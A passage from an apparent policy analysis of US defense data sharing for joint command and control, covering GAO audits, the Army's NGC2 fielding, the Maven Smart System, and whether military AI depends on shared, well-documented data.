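In 2023, CDAO began work on a "data integration layer" for all the services, to route data, take in feeds, convert them and control access. After a change of leadership it scaled back the plan, and officials now describe the layer as a computing environment that connects data where it is already stored. They told auditors that the Department will have no single repository or integration layer, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025).

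Several layers can still work. If 20 systems are divided among four layers and each layer connects to the other three, engineers need 26 connections (20 between systems and their layers, and six between layers), far fewer than the 190 needed to connect every pair of systems directly. But no single service has much reason to pay for the six connections between layers.

The Global Information Dominance Experiments are the Department's main attempt to connect the services' systems. Northern Command and NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, ran the early ones. CDAO revived the series in 2023 and has held an event about every 90 days, using live data on operational networks. Officials counted twelve events by the time of GAO's 2025 report. In one case CDAO joined two large data systems so that planners at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, could see immediately whether supplies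 would support a proposed operation. The planners had previously combined this information in documents and slides.

Central Command also told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after it adopted data-sharing and processing methods from one experiment. GAO gives neither the starting number nor the share of targets that were correct, and the increase could also have come from more analysts or heavier fighting. GAO found that the organizers had not shared their lessons widely, so other commands might be solving the same problems again.

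Hicks drew on these experiments on 21 February 2024, when she announced that the "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, quotes her as calling it "low latency and extremely reliable". She gave no figures for latency or reliability and, for security reasons, would not reveal where the capability was or what it was for. Secrecy is reasonable for a system that may help to find targets, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether the capability is a working link between two headquarters or something much larger.

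Data sharing with allies shows why the standard matters. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reported progress in July 2025, but the Air Force was developing the architecture to connect US commands with partner networks without clear standards for either a minimum viable release or full capability. Officials could therefore declare that either had been reached at almost any point.

### The auditors and the Department's replies

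GAO found in January 2023 that the Department did not yet know which existing systems would contribute to JADC2, what the whole effort would cost or when it would deliver. The services had started before there was a joint strategy and followed their own priorities. The Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to the Advanced Battle Management System and had delivered no new capability, partly because it kept changing the plans and the management. The CFT reported that almost all critical tasks in its implementation plan were on schedule, but many of those tasks were to produce standards, plans and reviews, which can be finished on time without connecting any systems.

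Two years later, GAO found the services and commands still working "largely in isolation". Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. A senior Air Force official said that people now mostly regarded the original slogan, "every sensor-to-every shooter", as unrealistic and unhelpful. A CFT document of October 2024 had replaced the slogan with 12 functions that systems should perform. The services welcomed these functions, but the Department still could not measure progress towards them.

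The auditors also found obstacles that no fabric or mesh would remove. Some contractors' APIs were proprietary, which the decrees forbid, although CDAO said its work with vendors on this was going well. Officials from several organizations feared being locked in to the supplier of an AI software suite that CDAO used in its experiments. Staff often classified data too restrictively, and the CFT's leaders said that such problems were beyond their authority. Even agreements with allies may not be enough, because the Department cannot put Australia and Japan on the same network if each shares data with the United States but not with the other.

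GAO recommended that the Department set up a framework to guide investment and measure progress, share the lessons of experiments, and deal with the main obstacles. The Department agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first, pointing to its process for managing groups of related programs. GAO replied that this process could work once it was mature, if it included clear guidance and a way to track progress. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, which means it had not confirmed enough action to close them. The Department may still have done some of the work.

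### Next Generation Command and Control

Of the services, the Army has publicly gone furthest with its own system, Next Generation Command and Control. The system has four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (computers and storage), data and applications. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) puts the fiscal year 2026 request at about $3.3 billion, with almost 90 percent for transport and infrastructure and $140 million, or 4 percent, for the data layer. A common data layer is therefore cheap to buy compared with those two layers, but the $140 million leaves out much of the work that units must do to organize their data.

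Anduril and Lockheed Martin built competing versions, Anduril with the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin with the 25th. In June 2026 the Army chose a common data layer under Anduril's lead. U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes this layer as an "edge-to-cloud data mesh". It runs on Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry, and a third company, Raft, supplies registries and conversion tools. Lockheed Martin stayed on to install the system in the 25th Division. Such a mesh divides ownership of the data but still depends heavily on a few companies' software.

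About 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Division tried the system in the Mojave Desert in July. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, reports that they liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications. But connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data the soldiers needed. Equipment also overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) notes that the Army had not connected the division's new drones to the system. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the division's commander called the system "functional but not optimized", which seems about right.

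It is less clear how the data layer behaves when links fail. After a test in early 2026, Army evaluators wrote that the transport layer had held up, though they had not fully stressed it. They left testing of the data layer's connection to the cloud under jamming to later events. The Army says its May exercise included cyber and electronic attacks, but it does not appear to have published how much data got through. The next user, I Corps, commands four divisions in the Pacific, where units may be thousands of miles apart and communications may be unreliable.

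Anduril's contract of October 2026 is worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, and the first $162.8 million is mainly for extending the data layer to I Corps. The company said at the time that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's system. That is a good principle, but every application has to use the data layer. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army spread the application work more widely, with $93.6 million for nine companies. By then III Armored Corps in Texas had begun to receive the basic layers, and was the first unit to give up its older network for them under a consolidated fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

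This mostly connects Army systems to one another. The evaluators reported data exchanges with joint and multinational partners, but the battery still depends on the Air Force to publish its tracks.

The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO found in August 2026 that the Army had neither a schedule by unit beyond 2027 nor an estimate of the total cost, and the Department accepted its recommendations to produce both. The equipment and software for the 4th Division alone cost over $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, excluding the corps and upkeep. In October, the head of the formation responsible for fielding the system said that the timing would depend on available resources, as Ceder (2026) reports in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*.

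## Testing the claim that military AI needs shared data first

The Army hopes that AI in its new command system will help commanders decide faster, and many officials argue that such AI is of little use until the data beneath it is in order. Brigadier General Parker of the CFT told Breaking Defense in 2021 that "we've got to have the data foundation" for JADC2 to work as a joint capability, but he did not say that AI had to wait for it. His only comment on AI was that machine learning at the tactical edge, close to the fighting, might need slightly different data rules depending on who owned the data. Lieutenant General Crall discussed standards in the same interview, but not AI.

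Parker also expected more than half of the data to come from outside the Department. The Department has little control over how others manage that data, and full compliance with Hicks's decrees would not change this.

Colonel Richard Becker of Army intelligence said in 2026 that integrating AI is really "about the data" and that the Department does not have a good grasp of where its data is, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*. The Department of the Air Force (2026) wrote in its AI strategy that it "cannot harness the potential of AI" without, among other things, an open data architecture.

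The AI principle in Norquist's 2020 strategy adds a premise about "training-quality datasets", which pair pieces of information with labels, such as a photograph with the word "launcher". The Department of Defense predicted that these datasets, and the models developers build from them, would increasingly become its most valuable digital assets. It also warned that competitors would gain if they obtained them.

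The argument is that developers need shared data to train a model, that the model needs it to give useful answers in operation, and that testers need it to decide whether anyone should trust those answers. The best public evidence on all three claims comes from the Maven Smart System.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite pictures. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, now puts the results on a commander's map. It combines satellite imagery, location data and intercepted communications, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

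Suppose a drone films the missile launcher. A vision model draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Another algorithm ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Users can also get answers to questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections with large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Cameron Stanley, head of the CDAO, said in March 2026 that this work had previously required eight or nine systems, and that people had moved detections between them by hand.

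The best-known measurement comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the corps could match the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. However, this compares exercises with a war, and Probasco gives no error rates for either.

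CSIS credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency attributed a tenfold gain in speed to computer vision and a further fivefold gain to language models. Central Command had credited a tenfold gain to methods of sharing and processing data. These gains may partly overlap. A trial could separate the effects of data sharing and AI by giving one team the combined map with the AI switched off, and another team the AI with the old eight or nine systems.

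### Training a model

The claim about training is weak for general tasks. Companies train language models on web text, books and code, and the Department buys them ready-made. Given a ten-page report, such a model can summarize it without the Department's archives.

Military sensor data is different, since few commercial models have been trained on infrared pictures of a new launcher. *Project Maven*, an encyclopedia article, puts Maven's training set at 4 million or more hand-labelled images of military objects. Even so, in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. The training images over-represented deserts, and the system did worse in other terrain.

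But the project started four years before the data decrees, and one well-funded office gathered and labelled the data it needed without waiting for the services to open their archives. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the Army's 4th Infantry Division has likewise trained models during its own exercises to pick out possible targets in sensor data. The Army also wants soldiers to be able to fine-tune ready-made models in the field by giving them some extra training on local data.

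Sharing would help most by making the data more varied. A unit in Colorado cannot photograph a Pacific coast in the rainy season, but the Navy or the Marines probably have such pictures. The Air Force also plans to use synthetic (computer-generated) data, which can supply rare scenes, but someone still needs real pictures to check that the synthetic ones look right.

### Answering a question in the field

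The claim about operation is much stronger. Suppose a commander asks which rocket battery should hit the launcher. Battery A is 30 kilometres away but has no rockets left, and Battery B is 45 kilometres away and has 12. If the model can reach the system that holds the batteries' positions but not the one that holds their rocket stocks, it will probably recommend A. A better model might warn that the stock figures are missing, but it could not supply them.

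Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that before such systems, people spent about 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analysing it. That was a remark in an interview, not a measurement, but it shows where the time might go. Take a job of 100 hours:

- With instant analysis and the old way of gathering data, the job takes 97 + 0 = 97 hours.
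- With the old analysis and gathering that takes a tenth of the time, it takes 9.7 + 3 = 12.7 hours.
- With both ten times faster, it takes 9.7 + 0.3 = 10 hours.

Most of the gain comes from joining the data, but the calculation leaves out work that nobody did before, which is where vision models matter most. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365), and data sharing would not supply them.

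Maven shows that operational AI needs joined data, but also that the joining can be limited. The 179 sources served particular commands and tasks. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) reports that soldiers, airmen and Marines shared targeting data through Maven at a Scarlet Dragon exercise in December 2025. They did not need the Department's personnel files or most of its other data to do this.

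### Testing and trusting the result

Lineage is the record of where data came from, when, and what people or software have done to it since. Without it, users can't tell an old position report from a new one. Two databases may also appear to confirm each other when one copied the other, so wider sharing can make a stale entry look more reliable.

Wrong labels can also spoil the tests. Suppose a test set has 100 pictures labelled "launcher", but 20 of them show fuel trucks. A model trained on labels from the same careless team might call all 100 launchers and score 100 percent, although it is right only 80 times. If the lineage shows that one team labelled both sets, a tester knows to have another team check them. Tampering is harder to spot by eye, but a digital signature can reveal that someone changed a record after its owner signed it. It gives no protection if the record was already wrong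 when signed, for example because the owner's radar was tracking a decoy.

A missile strike on a school shows how much a missing data link can matter. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Reuters (2026) reported on 11 March that outdated targeting data might have been the cause. According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry later found that US forces were probably responsible and traced the error to outdated intelligence.

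The United States had listed the site as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying American coverage, reports in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's supplier, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

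Blaming either the data or the AI alone would be too simple, because the Pentagon's investigators also cited staffing cuts and excessive reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted former officials who blamed the people who compiled the target lists, and argued that AI was unlikely to have made this mistake. Commercial pictures from 2018 already showed bright walls and a football pitch, so software that compared images might well have raised an alarm. A simpler rule, holding back any target whose use had not been confirmed by a review in the past year, might also have worked. It would not require AI, but every entry would need a reliable date and a named reviewer.

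Speed makes such checks more important. Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people share the work evenly, each has 72 seconds per decision. That is too little time to call an analyst about a note from 2019, so the target data has to include the warning.

### Letting AI put the data in order

One objection is that AI can do much of the tedious data work, so people need not finish that work before the military uses AI. The 2020 strategy already called for automated tagging wherever possible. Maven uses a language model to search the rules on what the United States may disclose to allies, and it automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. AI also writes much of the software at many technology companies, so it should make format converters cheaper to build.

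This is a good objection for translation. A model that finds values around 35,000 in a column headed "ALT" can infer that they are in feet, because airliners do not fly at 35,000 metres. A value of 3,000 could be in feet or metres, and the model would need the rest of the column or the aircraft's speed to infer which. But the radar's blind spot behind the northern ridge may not appear in the tracks. A model also cannot give itself access to a database whose owner refuses it, or obtain rights that the Department failed to buy.

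Errors also matter more in some catalogue fields than in others. If a model fills in the 8,400 catalogue values of an office with 400 data sets and gets 98 percent right, 168 are wrong, which may still be fewer than a tired clerk would get wrong. A clumsy title does little harm, but a wrong releasability mark may leak secrets or keep data from an ally. The office could let the model fill in everything and have a person check only the releasability marks and known limits, which comes to 800 values if each data set has one of each.

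### Starting before the data is ready

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth assumed that military AI need not wait for shared data. The Department of War ordered work on GenAI.mil, a site meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at all classification levels. The CDAO was to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release. The same memo also ordered enforcement of the data decrees, in parallel with the AI work. The Navy's July 2026 strategy likewise pursues promising AI projects and better data readiness at the same time, according to the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026).

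This is sensible for many tasks. A sergeant who wants a clearer maintenance report can paste in the draft and get help at once. A popular AI tool may even bring about the sharing that the decrees failed to achieve, because commanders who want the tool have a reason to connect their data. Industry sources told CSIS that the number of data sources feeding Maven had grown well beyond 179.

Deputy Secretary Feinberg seems to have drawn that lesson. In a memo of 9 March 2026, he made AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy and ordered that Maven become a permanent program, as DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports. Officials also considered combining Maven with the CDAO's Edge Data Mesh, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).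 The drawback is dependence on Palantir. A former senior defense official warned that making Maven the only command and control platform would lock the Department in for a decade.

The 30-day rule, meanwhile, makes trustworthy test data more urgent. Suppose the old model identifies 90 percent of vehicles correctly and its replacement 88 percent. If testers try each model on a separate random set of *n* pictures, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

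√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ *n*].

With 500 pictures per model this is about 2 percentage points, as large as the decline, which the testers could therefore easily miss. With 10,000 pictures it is about 0.4 points, and the decline is easy to see. Using the same pictures for both models would help, but a single battalion is still unlikely to have enough. Twenty units that pooled 500 well-labelled pictures each would have 10,000. The Department needs such comparisons anyway because it ordered its vendors to remove Anthropic's Claude, the first language model in Maven, after a dispute over limits on Claude's use.

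### Units that cannot use what they get

Another objection is that shared data will not help people who cannot act on it. Army and industry speakers discussed this problem in November 2026, and the headline of Myers (2026), *The Army wants its units to use more data*, adds that many units "aren't built to do so". The speakers thought AI might help move intelligence faster between higher and lower headquarters. The U.S. Army opinion piece *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data* similarly argues that data are inputs and that commanders still have to weigh the risks.

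Probasco thought that building Maven at XVIII Airborne Corps was perhaps more an organizational achievement than a technical one. The corps worked with developers in 90-day cycles, and engineers from the companies involved sat beside soldiers during exercises. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. A unit that had only received the same software and data feeds might not have known when to do that.

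Shared data is still necessary, since the 20 people in the corps's targeting cell could not have worked so fast with printouts from separate terminals. But the evidence suggests paying for trained staff and regular exercises as well as interfaces. It also suggests that commanders should measure progress as General Michael Kurilla did when he led the corps in the early exercises. He judged the developers by how efficiently his soldiers could find and hit targets, not by whether the platform had met its development milestones.
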